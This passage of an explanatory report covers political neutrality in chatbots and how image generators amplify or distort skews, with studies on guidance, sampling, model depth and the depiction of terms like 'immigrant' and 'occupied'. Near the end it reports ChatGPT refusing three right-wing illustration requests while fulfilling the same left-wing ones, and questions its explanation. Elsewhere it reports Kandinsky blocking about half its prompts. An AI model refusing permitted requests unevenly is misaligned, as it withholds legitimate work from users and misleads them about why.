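These rules reflect a dispute about what neutrality means. It could mean giving each side similar space, as the balanced answers in Stray and colleagues' experiment did. This works well for the death penalty, where people can agree on the facts and still disagree about what matters most. But on a factual question, such as whether the climate is warming, equal space would make a false claim look as credible as a well-supported one. Harrison reports Hall's further concern that neutral answers could favour the status quo.

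Hagendorff argues that accuracy and avoiding harm should come first, even if the result leans left. In his view, training a model to be harmless builds in a concern with harm and fairness, which liberals emphasise, but not with loyalty, authority or sanctity, which conservatives also value. Training it to be honest means following expert consensus, which parts of the right reject on subjects such as climate change and vaccines. He concludes that a well-trained model will unavoidably lean left, and that researchers who treat this as a defect are arguing against training models to be harmless and honest.

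The argument is more convincing for factual disputes than for conflicts of values. Accuracy may require a model to reject a false claim about vaccines, but it cannot settle whether parents should receive school vouchers. Fulay and colleagues also found that models trained on facts preferred right-leaning statements about taxes, which weakens the claim that truthfulness leads to the left on every issue. Hagendorff attributes the lean to post-training, but several studies found it in base models.

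Stray and colleagues define neutrality by its effect on readers. They first rule out any answer a model could give if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. Among the remaining answers, the neutral one is the one for which the two sides' approval is closest to equal. They compare this to mediation, where both parties have to trust the mediator. The definition also works in countries where politics does not divide neatly into left and right, because it needs only people's positions on the issue.

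In their experiment, the balanced answer came closest to this standard on 60 per cent of the issues. Participants' approval of it was on average less than 10 per cent below their approval of an answer that took their own side, but the gap reached 26 per cent among conservatives on abortion and 14 per cent among liberals on cutting police budgets. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin". Approval also cannot show whether an answer is true. Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing issues that depend on values. They suggest that requiring opponents' approval would discourage false claims, but they did not test this.

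Each standard has different implications for contested terms. "Estate tax" and "death tax" identify the same levy, so accuracy is not a reason to choose one over the other. Balance might lead a model to mention both names, which would give a campaign slogan the same standing as the official term. If the standard is approval by both sides, researchers could test the choice by showing people the same answer with different labels. Stray and colleagues compared whole answers, so their results do not show how much of readers' approval depends on the labels.

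## How image generators copy or exaggerate their training data

Researchers can study exaggeration more directly in some image generators than in most chatbots because the training data is public. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, learned from LAION, which lists billions of web images with their captions. The best-controlled studies concern gender, occupation and simple attributes such as colour, which a program can recognise in a picture more reliably than a political frame. Applying their results to terms such as "illegal immigrant" is therefore an inference.

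### Matching captions to prompts

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of 62 occupations with its training images. For each occupation they generated 500 images from each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They then sampled 500 training images whose captions mentioned the occupation, and a program classified the gender of the people in both sets. They defined bias amplification as

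A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images, T is the percentage in the training images, and the vertical bars mean ignoring any minus sign. A model that copies its data scores 0, and one that exaggerates the skew scores above 0.

Women made up 25 per cent of the engineers in the training images but only 10 per cent of those in the output, an amplification of 15 percentage points. However, many of the training captions mentioned gender, while the prompts did not. Women were 40 per cent of the engineers in images whose captions mentioned gender and 10 per cent in the rest, so the model showed no amplification relative to training images whose captions, like the prompts, left gender out.

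The two groups of captions differ because people tend to mention what they find unusual. In the training data, 68 per cent of captions for female mechanics mentioned gender, compared with 30 per cent for male mechanics. If the same rates applied to 25 women and 75 men, the captions without a gender word would cover about 8 women and 53 men, so women would make up 13 per cent of that group. A model that learned those captions perfectly would seem to exaggerate the imbalance to anyone who compared its output with the 25 per cent in the full set.

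Before any corrections, the average amplification across occupations was 12.57 points. Seshadri and colleagues then tried leaving out captions that mentioned gender, and choosing the captions closest in wording to the prompts. The second correction matters because a word can refer to several kinds of people. Captions containing "president" included company presidents and a basketball executive, while the prompt mostly produced images of national leaders.

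| Training captions used for the comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Those without gender words | 8.66 |
| Those worded most like the prompt | 6.76 |
| Those worded most like the prompt, without gender words | 4.35 |

The remaining difference depended on the prompt. It was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of", which could be chance, and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of". Small changes in wording could even reverse a skew. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

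Finally, Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions themselves as prompts, and average amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure is low partly because more than half of the captions stated the person's gender, and the model nearly always depicted that gender. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. Both figures are too large to be due to chance, so some exaggeration remained even with identical wording, but most of the original 12.57 points came from the choice of comparison.

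The method leaves out occupations in which the majority gender differed between the training images and the output. Stable Diffusion interprets prompts with part of CLIP, a separate model that links text with images. Some of the skew could come from CLIP's training data, which is secret. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, still uses the uncorrected figures, a fall from 25 to 10 per cent, as its example of amplification.

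Anyone testing a political term would need the same correction. Suppose caption writers usually add "violent" when a protest turns violent but rarely add "peaceful" when it does not. Pictures captioned just "protest" would then show less violence than pictures of protests in general, and a generator that copied them accurately would seem to underrepresent violence. A fair test would compare the pictures generated from a prompt with training pictures whose captions are worded like it, so "immigrants" and "illegal immigrants" would each need a separate comparison set.

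### How much of the skew the data predicts

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, tested copying on a much larger scale. They used software to find and label about 200 million people in an earlier LAION collection of 400 million captioned images. They then used two early versions of Stable Diffusion to generate 742,000 images of thousands of kinds of people, such as sailors and homeowners. For each kind, they compared the share of women in the generated images with the share in training images whose captions used the word for it.

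The two shares had a correlation of 0.80, so a linear fit to the data explains about 64 per cent of the variation in the output. This is good evidence that the generators broadly follow their data. But as with the language models that Ceron and colleagues studied, a high correlation does not rule out exaggeration. In addition, Stable Diffusion learned from a larger, related collection, not the one that Girrbach and colleagues labelled.

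Girrbach and colleagues found that people whom software labelled Middle Eastern appeared about three times as often in images with captions containing words about crime as their share of the whole collection would predict. People labelled Black appeared 51 per cent more often than expected, and people labelled white appeared 22 per cent less often. The software assigned these labels by appearance, and human annotators often disagreed about them. The researchers could not establish whether the generators reproduced racial skews, because too few of the images paired the words they tested with people who were not white.

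### What guidance does to the mix

Even a model that has learned its captions perfectly may not reproduce their proportions, because of guidance. At each step of removing noise, the generator makes one prediction using the prompt and another without it. It then starts from the unprompted prediction and moves towards the prompted one, and the guidance scale, w, sets how far. At w = 1 it stops at the prompted prediction, which is ordinary sampling, while at w = 3 it goes three times as far. According to *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026), values above 1 make images fit the prompt better but often reduce their variety and oversaturate their colours. Typical defaults are well above 1, such as 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4 for the newer FLUX.2.

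In an idealised version of guidance, the probability of producing an image x is proportional to

p(x | prompt)^w × p(x)^(1−w)

where p(x | prompt) is the image's probability given the prompt and p(x) is its probability without one. When w is above 1, the second exponent is negative, so the formula divides by p(x) and penalises images that are common whatever the prompt.

Suppose 60 per cent of the images for a prompt have some attribute, 50 per cent of images made without a prompt have it, and w is 3. The weight for images with the attribute is 0.6³ / 0.5² = 0.864, and the weight for the others is 0.4³ / 0.5² = 0.256. The attribute's share becomes 0.864 / 1.12, or 77 per cent. If 80 per cent of the images made without a prompt have the attribute instead, the weights are 0.6³ / 0.8² = 0.34 and 0.4³ / 0.2² = 1.6, and the share falls to 17 per cent.

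| Attribute's share without a prompt | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 84% | 95% | over 99% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 77% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 60% | 36% | 17% | 3% |

Guidance exaggerates the features that distinguish a prompt's images from other images, which may not be the most common features of those images. It can make the less likely of two options the more likely one, which lowering a language model's temperature cannot do.

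For a political term, the effect could be large. Suppose 60 per cent of the pictures for "immigrants" show everyday scenes and 40 per cent show a border fence, but only 1 per cent of all pictures show a border fence. Even at w = 2, the formula gives the fence 98 per cent of the output. If instead 3 per cent of the pictures for the term showed crowds storming a fence, and 0.1 per cent of all pictures did, that frame's share would rise to 49 per cent. An extreme frame could therefore become common in the output without being common in the captions, as long as it is even rarer elsewhere.

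These calculations treat all the pictures in a frame as equally typical of the prompt. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, give a condition under which the idealised formula keeps the mix of groups unchanged: scores for how well pictures fit the prompt must have the same distribution in each group, not just the same average. Suppose two frames each make up half of the pictures, both with and without the prompt. Every picture in the first frame scores 1, while half of those in the second score 1.5 and half score 0.5. At w = 3 the formula cubes the scores, so the first frame's average weight stays at 1 while the second's becomes (3.375 + 0.125) / 2 = 1.75, and the second frame's share rises from 50 to 64 per cent. A frame with some highly iconic pictures could gain in the same way.

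Real generators do not follow the formula exactly, because they combine the two predictions at every level of noise. Combining two noisy distributions gives a different result from combining the distributions first and then adding noise. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies of this mismatch. One of them, *What does guidance do?* (2024), proves that in certain simple cases stronger guidance pushes images towards the edge of the range that fits the prompt, rather than towards its most typical examples. Images at this mathematical edge need not be politically extreme.

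Pfrommer and colleagues also found that guidance can skew an even split. They chose prompts for which a version of FLUX.2 divided its images almost equally between two options, such as a subject facing left or right. As their theory had predicted, increasing guidance favoured the option that the generator produced when the researchers removed most of the broad structure from the starting noise. The other option became rarer but still appeared at high settings. This suggests that the formula's most lopsided predictions, such as 98 per cent for the border fence, overstate what a real generator would do.

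### Testing guidance on real generators

Kim and colleagues first tested the effect of guidance on a toy dataset of handwritten digits. They coloured each digit red or green, with the share of red rising from 20 per cent for one digit to 80 per cent for another. With guidance off, the generator reproduced these proportions to within about 2 percentage points. Increasing the guidance pushed the proportions further apart, with about two thirds of the change occurring between the two lowest settings. In this experiment, most of the exaggeration came from guidance rather than training.

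They then varied the guidance scale in three text-to-image generators: Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2. In FLUX.2, the share of women in images of an occupation differed by an average of 15.9 percentage points between the settings that produced the most and the fewest women. A study that uses a single setting, like the one by Seshadri and colleagues, would miss this variation.

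As guidance increased, occupations tended to gain women in Stable Diffusion 3 if they had more than 61 per cent women at low guidance, and to lose them otherwise. In FLUX.2 the dividing line was 63 per cent. An occupation with 55 per cent women would therefore tend to move towards men in both models, so guidance does not simply favour the majority. The formula predicts these dividing lines if the generators produce about 61 and 63 per cent women without a prompt. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 the line was below 50 per cent, which fits a training collection that shows more men than women.

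To test the explanation, the researchers shifted the unprompted prediction towards "male" so that it no longer leaned female. The dividing line then moved to 52 per cent in Stable Diffusion 3 and 50 per cent in FLUX.2. Because they changed only the unprompted prediction, this is stronger evidence than a correlation. It does not show why the newer generators lean female without a prompt, and their developers have not published the training data that might explain it.

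In FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased men's share of the images in 96 per cent of tests on occupations where most American workers are men, but increased women's share in only 40 per cent of tests on occupations where most are women. Testing only male-dominated occupations, such as engineer and pilot, would therefore wrongly suggest that stronger guidance almost always exaggerates the majority.

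The largest group predicted the effect of guidance even less reliably when there were more than two groups. When Kim and colleagues classified Stable Diffusion 3's images into four racial groups, guidance increased the largest group's share in images of authors but reduced it in images of singers and scientists. In images of photographers, two groups' shares increased. There are usually more than two political frames as well, so knowing which is most common in the captions may not be enough to predict which one guidance will amplify.

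### Sampling steps and model depth

Other settings also affect the mix. In *How I Met Your Bias* (2026), Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues kept trained generators fixed and changed only how they produced images. When they asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men rose from 94.9 to 98.7 per cent as they increased the number of steps used to remove noise. A score for image quality soon levelled off while the skew kept growing, so a developer who chose the number of steps by quality alone could increase the skew without improving quality.

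Without a matching set of captions for lawyers, that test cannot show whether any setting exaggerates the training data. Roos and colleagues could compare output with training data because they had trained their own generators. In one dataset, each digit had an assigned background colour, which appeared with it 90 per cent of the time. Matching colours were less common in the output than in the data when the generator used few steps, and more common when it used many. The same trained model could therefore appear to weaken or amplify the skew in its data, depending on the number of steps.

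The researchers suggest that taking few steps introduces numerical errors, which push some images away from the most common patterns. They argue that using a very large number of steps most closely reflects what the model has learned. If so, a fast setting may hide part of a model's skew. In some of their tests, adding fresh noise during sampling generally made the skew worse, though it might be expected to increase variety.

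In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) examined how a model's depth affects bias. They trained generators of different depths on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and produced 10,000 images. The generators took no prompts, so mismatched captions and guidance could not affect the result. Men made up 41.68 per cent of the training images.

| Encoding blocks in the generator | Men in the output |
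|---|---|
| 2 | 40.33% |
| 2, with about as many parameters as the 6-block model | 40.85% |
| 3 | 39.18% |
| 4 | 37.22% |
| 5 | 30.36% |
| 6 | 28.85% |

The deepest model amplified the skew by 12.8 points, according to Seshadri and colleagues' formula. The large two-block model stayed close to the data, so parameter count does not explain the difference. Hakemi and colleagues argue that deeper models use more abstract representations, which merge similar training images and tend to give the merged versions the majority's features. The deeper models' pictures were also more varied by a standard measure of visual difference. A generator can therefore produce pictures that look very different from one another and still exaggerate the skew in who or what they show.

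This is the clearest evidence here that a generator can exaggerate a majority even when its prompts and guidance don't contribute. But the models were small, and the experiments used only faces and handwritten digits. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2 also have a different internal design, so making them deeper might not have the same effect.

### Training on generated images

People post generated images online, where crawlers can collect them for training future models. If each model exaggerated any skew in its training images, the skew could grow with every round. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, tested one round of this process. They took two collections of captioned photographs, the larger with about 2.8 million images, and replaced 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the photographs with Stable Diffusion images made from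 the same captions. They then trained new models on each mixture.

The results were mixed. As the share of generated images grew, models that match images with text showed a smaller gap in accuracy between pictures of men and women, but a larger gap between age groups. The gap between lighter and darker skin stayed the same on one test, and half of the results for these models showed no clear trend. Captions from one of the two captioning models became more closely tied to skin tone. Chen and colleagues suggest that the original photographs may already have been as skewed as the generated images, and that Stable Diffusion's blurry faces may have obscured features such as gender.

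The choice of prompts may be another reason. Chen and colleagues used the original captions as prompts, and Seshadri and colleagues found very little amplification under that condition. Chen and colleagues assumed that people describe the image they want as they would caption a photograph. But the images people post could be more skewed than those in this experiment if they come from short prompts such as "a lawyer" or "immigrants", with guidance well above 1.

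The new models also matched or described images instead of generating them, so the study did not test whether an image generator exaggerates its predecessor's output. To test that for a political term, researchers would have to train a series of generators, each on pictures the previous one made from short prompts, and count how often each framing of the term appears in each round.

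## How image generators depict contested political terms

A picture has to show details that a sentence can leave out. A generator asked for "an immigrant" usually has to give the person a sex, age, skin colour, mood and location. Each of these details can suggest a frame. For example, a tired woman holding a child suggests need, and an angry young man at a fence suggests a threat.

In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) used Stable Diffusion XL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, to make more than 1,000 portraits for each prompt, and blended each prompt's portraits into a single face. Software estimated the sex, skin tone and expression of each blended face. Skin tone is rated from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), and the percentages are the software's confidence in each expression.

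| Prompt | Sex | Skin tone | Happy | Sad | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An immigrant | Man | 8 | 0.2% | 35.8% | 36.7% |
| A refugee | Man | 8 | 0.1% | 58.5% | 28.4% |
| A deportee | Man | 9 | 0.0% | 3.4% | 49.1% |
| An activist | Man | 8 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 23.2% |
| A capitalist | Man | 6 | 0.4% | 56.3% | 1.5% |
| A philanthropist | Man | 7 | 82.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Software rated the face in the blended *GLEaN* portrait of a refugee as mainly sad and the face in the deportee portrait as mainly angry, although the same person can be a refugee and a deportee in different years. These ratings are rough, since the software also rated the blended farmer as 100 per cent sad. Blending also hides variety, so the portraits show a typical face for each term but not how often the generator departs from it.

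Some images can leave an ambiguity in the prompt unresolved. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, Park, Min and colleagues (2026) gave recent generators prompts that described two people without saying which of them did something, such as whether a truck driver or an optometrist failed to help with an event. Human annotators recorded whether each image gave the role to the person a stereotype would suggest, to the other person, or to neither. The table shows the results for English prompts given to Google's Nano Banana 2, with the middle column calculated from the other two.

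| Format | Stereotyped person | Other person | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 17% | 10% | 72% |
| Storyboard | 35% | 23% | 42% |
| Four-panel comic | 45% | 36% | 19% |

The researchers emphasise that comics produced more stereotyped images than photographs did, but comics also produced more images that went against the stereotype. Among images that did one or the other, the stereotyped share fell from 63 per cent in photographs to 55 per cent in comics, a difference that could be due to chance with about 70 prompts per format. The main effect of telling a story was that the generator had to depict one or the other.

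This test left out political orientation and four other categories because they were hard to show in images or available in only one of the test's two languages. The prompts did include one political label, North Korean defector, and the generators repeatedly showed the defector in worn-out or military-style clothes.

### How left and right media illustrate the same topic

Many of the pictures that generators learn from come from news sites, where editors chose them to accompany a story. In *Predicting the Politics of an Image Using Webly Supervised Data*, Thomas and Kovashka (2019) tested whether those choices differ between left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets. They searched both groups of outlets for topics such as immigration, terrorism and LGBT rights, and collected about 1.08 million images after removing duplicates. They trained a program to predict which side had published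 each image.

The program was right 71 per cent of the time from the image alone, compared with about half the time for guessing, and 80 per cent of the time when it could also use the article. The two sides therefore illustrate these topics differently, but with much overlap. In one pair of similar images about terrorism, the left-leaning outlet showed a white domestic terrorist and the right-leaning outlet showed Middle Eastern men.

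Not all of that accuracy reflects framing. The program focused most on the faces of public figures and on logos, such as that of Fox News, which reveal the publisher but little about the topic. When Thomas and Kovashka showed 3,237 of the images to at least three Americans each, a majority agreed on a political side for only 993, or 31 per cent. The source labels are also imperfect, because an outlet may print an opponent's image to criticise it.

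But a generator learns from all its training images together, so it can pick up a pattern that few of them show clearly on their own. Thomas and Kovashka trained another program to predict from an image which words would appear in the article beside it. The program predicted "immigrant" most strongly for pictures of the border wall and of Hispanic people.

### Four possible causes of a skew

If an image generator usually draws an immigrant as an angry man at a border wall, its training data may include few pictures of immigrants doing anything else. Or the pictures may be varied but the captions may not be. A photograph of a surgeon born in Syria will probably be captioned "surgeon", so the generator will not learn to connect the photograph with the word "immigrant".

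The other two causes arise after training. Many systems use a language model to rewrite or expand the user's prompt, so "an immigrant" may reach the generator as a paragraph describing a man, his clothes and his surroundings. Safety filters can also block a prompt, discard a finished picture or change what it shows. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* calls it "censorship bias" when these filters suppress or alter content for some identities but not others.

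Researchers need access to the training data to distinguish the effect of the images from that of the captions. Anyone can see that a generator has refused a prompt, but researchers can detect that it has silently rewritten one only by reading the rewritten prompt or switching the rewriting off. AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, which describes an audit using the names of German candidates for the European Parliament, criticizes companies for hiding from users how they correct bias.

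### "Terrorist", "communist" and "refugee"

In *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, Porikli and Porikli (2025) made about 50 images for each of 160 topics with each of two generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1, and people labelled the images. The topics included political labels, in prompts such as "a photo of a communist person". Porikli and Porikli used downloaded copies of the generators and did not add to or refine the prompts, so prompt rewriting is unlikely to have caused any skew they found.

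| Label in the prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Flux-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 64% white, 26% Black | 100% white |
| Republican | 100% white | 100% white |
| Communist | 52% East Asian, 26% Black, 20% white | 90% white, 10% East Asian |
| Terrorist | 98% Middle Eastern | 67% Middle Eastern, 33% white |

Porikli and Porikli write that more than 90 per cent of the "terrorist" images from both generators showed Middle Eastern people, but their table shows 67 per cent for Flux-1. That is still a strong association, since Flux-1 produced no Middle Eastern people when the prompts described personal qualities, such as "smart" or "poor".

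Porikli and Porikli also collected 8,000 pictures from Google Images using the same prompts. The search results were much less racially skewed than the generators' output on subjects such as jobs, emotions and families. But they give no Google figures for the political labels, so their study cannot show whether the generators exaggerate what a search for "terrorist" would find. Search results are also a poor substitute for training data, because Google ranks and filters them. Girrbach and colleagues provide better evidence for Stable Diffusion. They found that people whom software labelled Middle Eastern appeared unusually often in LAION images with captions about crime. Guidance could then have strengthened the association.

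For *Pixels of Prejudice*, Elhosary (2025) used OpenAI's DALL·E 3 in August 2024 to make 1,200 images of the kind a newsroom might use, covering seven news topics, including migration, terrorism and the war in Gaza. The generator typically depicted immigrants and refugees as Arab or Middle Eastern, and often showed refugee women in hijabs. Thomas and Kovashka's program, which learned from American news images, instead associated "immigrant" with Hispanic people, so the ethnicity linked to the word varies between systems.

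The nationality named in a prompt affected both the people and the setting that DALL·E 3 drew. For "Syrian refugee crisis", it drew a dishevelled man holding a child in a dusty place, and for "Ukrainian refugee crisis", a mother in a clean, orderly place. It nearly always drew terrorists as Middle Eastern. When Elhosary asked for Western terrorists, the faces changed, but some of the figures still wore a keffiyeh, a traditional Arab headscarf. It drew a poor family in a food queue with dark skin and ragged clothes, but when Elhosary added the word "hopeful", it drew a well-groomed family with lighter skin and blue eyes.

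Elhosary blames training data dominated by Western material, but could not examine that data or separate its effect from that of rewriting. Elhosary classed 55 per cent of the images as negatively framed, but this and the other overall percentages are hard to interpret because only 35 of the 300 prompts were neutral. Another 230 were follow-ups that Elhosary wrote in response to earlier pictures, often to correct a stereotype. The four images from each prompt were almost identical, so the study provides far less independent evidence than 1,200 distinct images would. Elhosary did not compare the images with real populations or news photographs, so although the study can identify stereotypes, it cannot show how much the images exaggerate.

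### "Occupied" and "liberated" in Ukraine

Russia's government calls its capture of Ukrainian cities liberation, and Russian law forbids calling it an occupation. Makhortykh and Bareikytė (2025), in *Generic visuality of war?*, tested both words on Midjourney, an American generator, and Kandinsky, which belongs to Sber, a majority state-owned Russian bank. In March 2024 they asked each generator for "a professional photo" of 41 Ukrainian cities. The 246 prompts described each city as under attack, occupied or liberated, by either Russia or NATO. NATO had done none of these things in Ukraine, but the researchers included it to see how the generators handled a fiction that features in Russian disinformation.

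Midjourney returned images for every prompt. Prompts with "attack" produced scenes of combat, whichever army they named. "Occupied by Russia" and "liberated by Russia" produced similar scenes, with few ruins and more Orthodox churches. For Mariupol and Popasna, which Russian forces had destroyed before occupying, "occupied" produced attractive, undamaged cities with churches. A user who chose "occupied", which condemns Russia's presence, could therefore get an image that fits Russia's account.

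Makhortykh and Bareikytė suggest that the churches in these pictures come from a stereotype of Russia as an Orthodox country. If so, the word "Russia" may have influenced the pictures more than the choice between "occupied" and "liberated". The army named in the prompt clearly mattered, since NATO prompts produced more military vehicles and aircraft.

Kandinsky blocked 49 per cent of the prompts, including every one about a Russian attack. It returned some pictures of NATO attacks, so a general rule against violence cannot fully explain the blocking. Yet it also blocked some prompts about "liberation" by Russia, the Russian government's own term, and allowed some about Russian occupation. The researchers had planned to name Ukraine as a third party to the fighting but dropped it because Kandinsky blocked any prompt containing the word "Ukraine".

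The pictures that Kandinsky did return were mostly grey views of ruined buildings from above, as if from a drone. Midjourney's were more colourful and showed the city from street level more than 30 per cent of the time. The two systems have different designs, training data and rules, so it is hard to tell why their pictures differ. The blocked prompts point to a safety rule, because a generator trained on skewed images would still produce a picture. Makhortykh and Bareikytė warn that their results for particular prompts may not generalise, because a generator's output varies by chance.

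Both generators rarely showed people and almost never showed the dead or wounded. Laba, Roman and Parmelee (2025), in *Memory of the multitude and representation in AI-generated images of war*, found a similar gap in 200 pictures of the same war from Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. Rules against gore could explain the gap, but so could the training images. Laba and colleagues cite research in which injured Ukrainian civilians appeared in less than 3 per cent of the war photographs in the New York Times and a Ukrainian outlet, and in none of those in the Guardian or a Russian outlet.

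News photographs of some earlier wars were much more graphic. Studies that Laba and colleagues review found that graphic images made up 30 to 40 per cent of those in American and Saudi-owned newspapers' coverage of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the war in Afghanistan, and 23 to 30 per cent of those in British newspapers' coverage of the 2006 war in Lebanon. A generator trained on decades of news photographs would probably have seen many injured people, so safety rules are a more likely explanation. An experiment that removed the rules from one generator could show whether they are the cause, but neither team ran one.

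### Left-wing, right-wing and default pictures

Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, tested whether default pictures more closely resemble left-wing or right-wing ones. In early 2024 they asked ChatGPT to illustrate 19 themes from a Pew Research Center quiz on politics, each from a general, a left-wing and a right-wing perspective. ChatGPT wrote a description of each picture, and DALL·E 3 drew it.

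GPT-4 then scored the general picture's similarity to each partisan picture from 0 to 100 per cent. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini also scored the written descriptions the same way. The table gives the scores for two themes and how much higher the left-wing version scored on average across all 19.

| Judge and material | Government size: left / right | US military supremacy: left / right | Average lead of the left |
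|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, pictures | 75 / 30 | 20 / 85 | 23.9 points |
| GPT-4, descriptions | 85 / 20 | 40 / 70 | 26.6 points |
| Gemini, descriptions | 80 / 20 | 70 / 50 | 25.5 points |

The default pictures were closer to the left-wing ones overall, as in most audits of text, but not on every theme. For military supremacy, the default and right-wing pictures both showed American aircraft carriers with advanced fighter jets, while the left-wing one showed a mechanical Grim Reaper surrounded by weapons and peace protesters. GPT-4 rated the default picture as closer to the right-wing one, but Gemini, given the descriptions, did not.

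In the study, ChatGPT's descriptions leaned about as much as the pictures did, so the lean was already present before DALL·E 3 drew anything. This is good evidence that rewriting prompts can introduce a political skew, although DALL·E 3 might have had a similar lean without the rewriting.

The size of the lean is much less certain. Motoki and colleagues made only one picture per theme and perspective, 57 in all, and another run might have given different scores. AI models did all the judging, and GPT-4 assessed pictures it had described itself. The measure also depends on how ChatGPT depicts each side. Its right-wing picture of government was a gloomy black-and-white scene of an oppressive state and a poor population, while the general and left-wing pictures were colourful and cheerful. If ChatGPT's version of a right-wing view is a caricature, almost any ordinary picture will look closer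 to the left.

ChatGPT refused to illustrate three themes from a right-wing perspective: racial and ethnic equality, racial disparities, and transgender acceptance. It refused none from a left-wing perspective, though the requests were otherwise identical. When the researchers asked why, its response was that such images could "propagate stereotypes, misinformation, or bias", but a model's explanation of its own refusal may not be accurate. Like Kandinsky's blocked prompts, these refusals are more likely to come from safety training or rules than from a shortage of suitable pictures in the training data.

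Safety rules do not always stop image generators from depicting partisan claims. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that Google's Nano Banana Pro would make a realistic image of a Fox News broadcast showing the false claim that 59 per cent of "illegal immigrants" collect food stamps.

### Prompts that users do not see

Prompt rewriting may also explain why some generators skew in the opposite direction from others. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found that two versions of Stable Diffusion favoured men, while DALL-E showed many more women than men in most of their tests. They noticed that OpenAI was changing their prompts and suggest this as a possible reason. If they are right, a company's attempt to correct a skew in its training data can produce the opposite skew.

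*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) tested this stage more directly in open systems. In some newer generators, a language model interprets the user's prompt according to hidden instructions, called a system prompt, and converts it into numbers that the generator uses to make the picture. The researchers gave these language models prompts such as "a botanist", with and without the system prompt, and translated the numbers back into words.

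The translated text often mentioned a gender or other personal characteristics that the user had not when the system prompt was included, and much less often when it was left out. Because the researchers changed only the instructions, this is strong evidence that instructions can add assumptions about a person before the generator draws anything. The characteristics in the translated text matched those in the pictures 64 per cent of the time, so the text only partly predicts the picture.

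The same researchers found that four generators that use language models in this way had more skewed output than four that do not. This evidence is weaker, because the two groups also differ in training data and design. An AI model labelled the people in the pictures, though two others mostly agreed with it. The study measured skew as distance from an equal mix of groups, not from the training data. Its prompts described occupations, so it shows how hidden instructions could give "an immigrant" a sex and an ethnicity but does not establish that this happens.

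Outsiders cannot run this test on most commercial systems. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) used four prompts such as "a person, photorealistic" to make 3,200 images in January 2026 with Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. More than 96 per cent of the people in each generator's images were white, but Google's generator showed women more often than men, while OpenAI's did the reverse. Balestri could not see either company's training data, rewritten prompts or safety rules, any of which might explain the difference in sex ratio.
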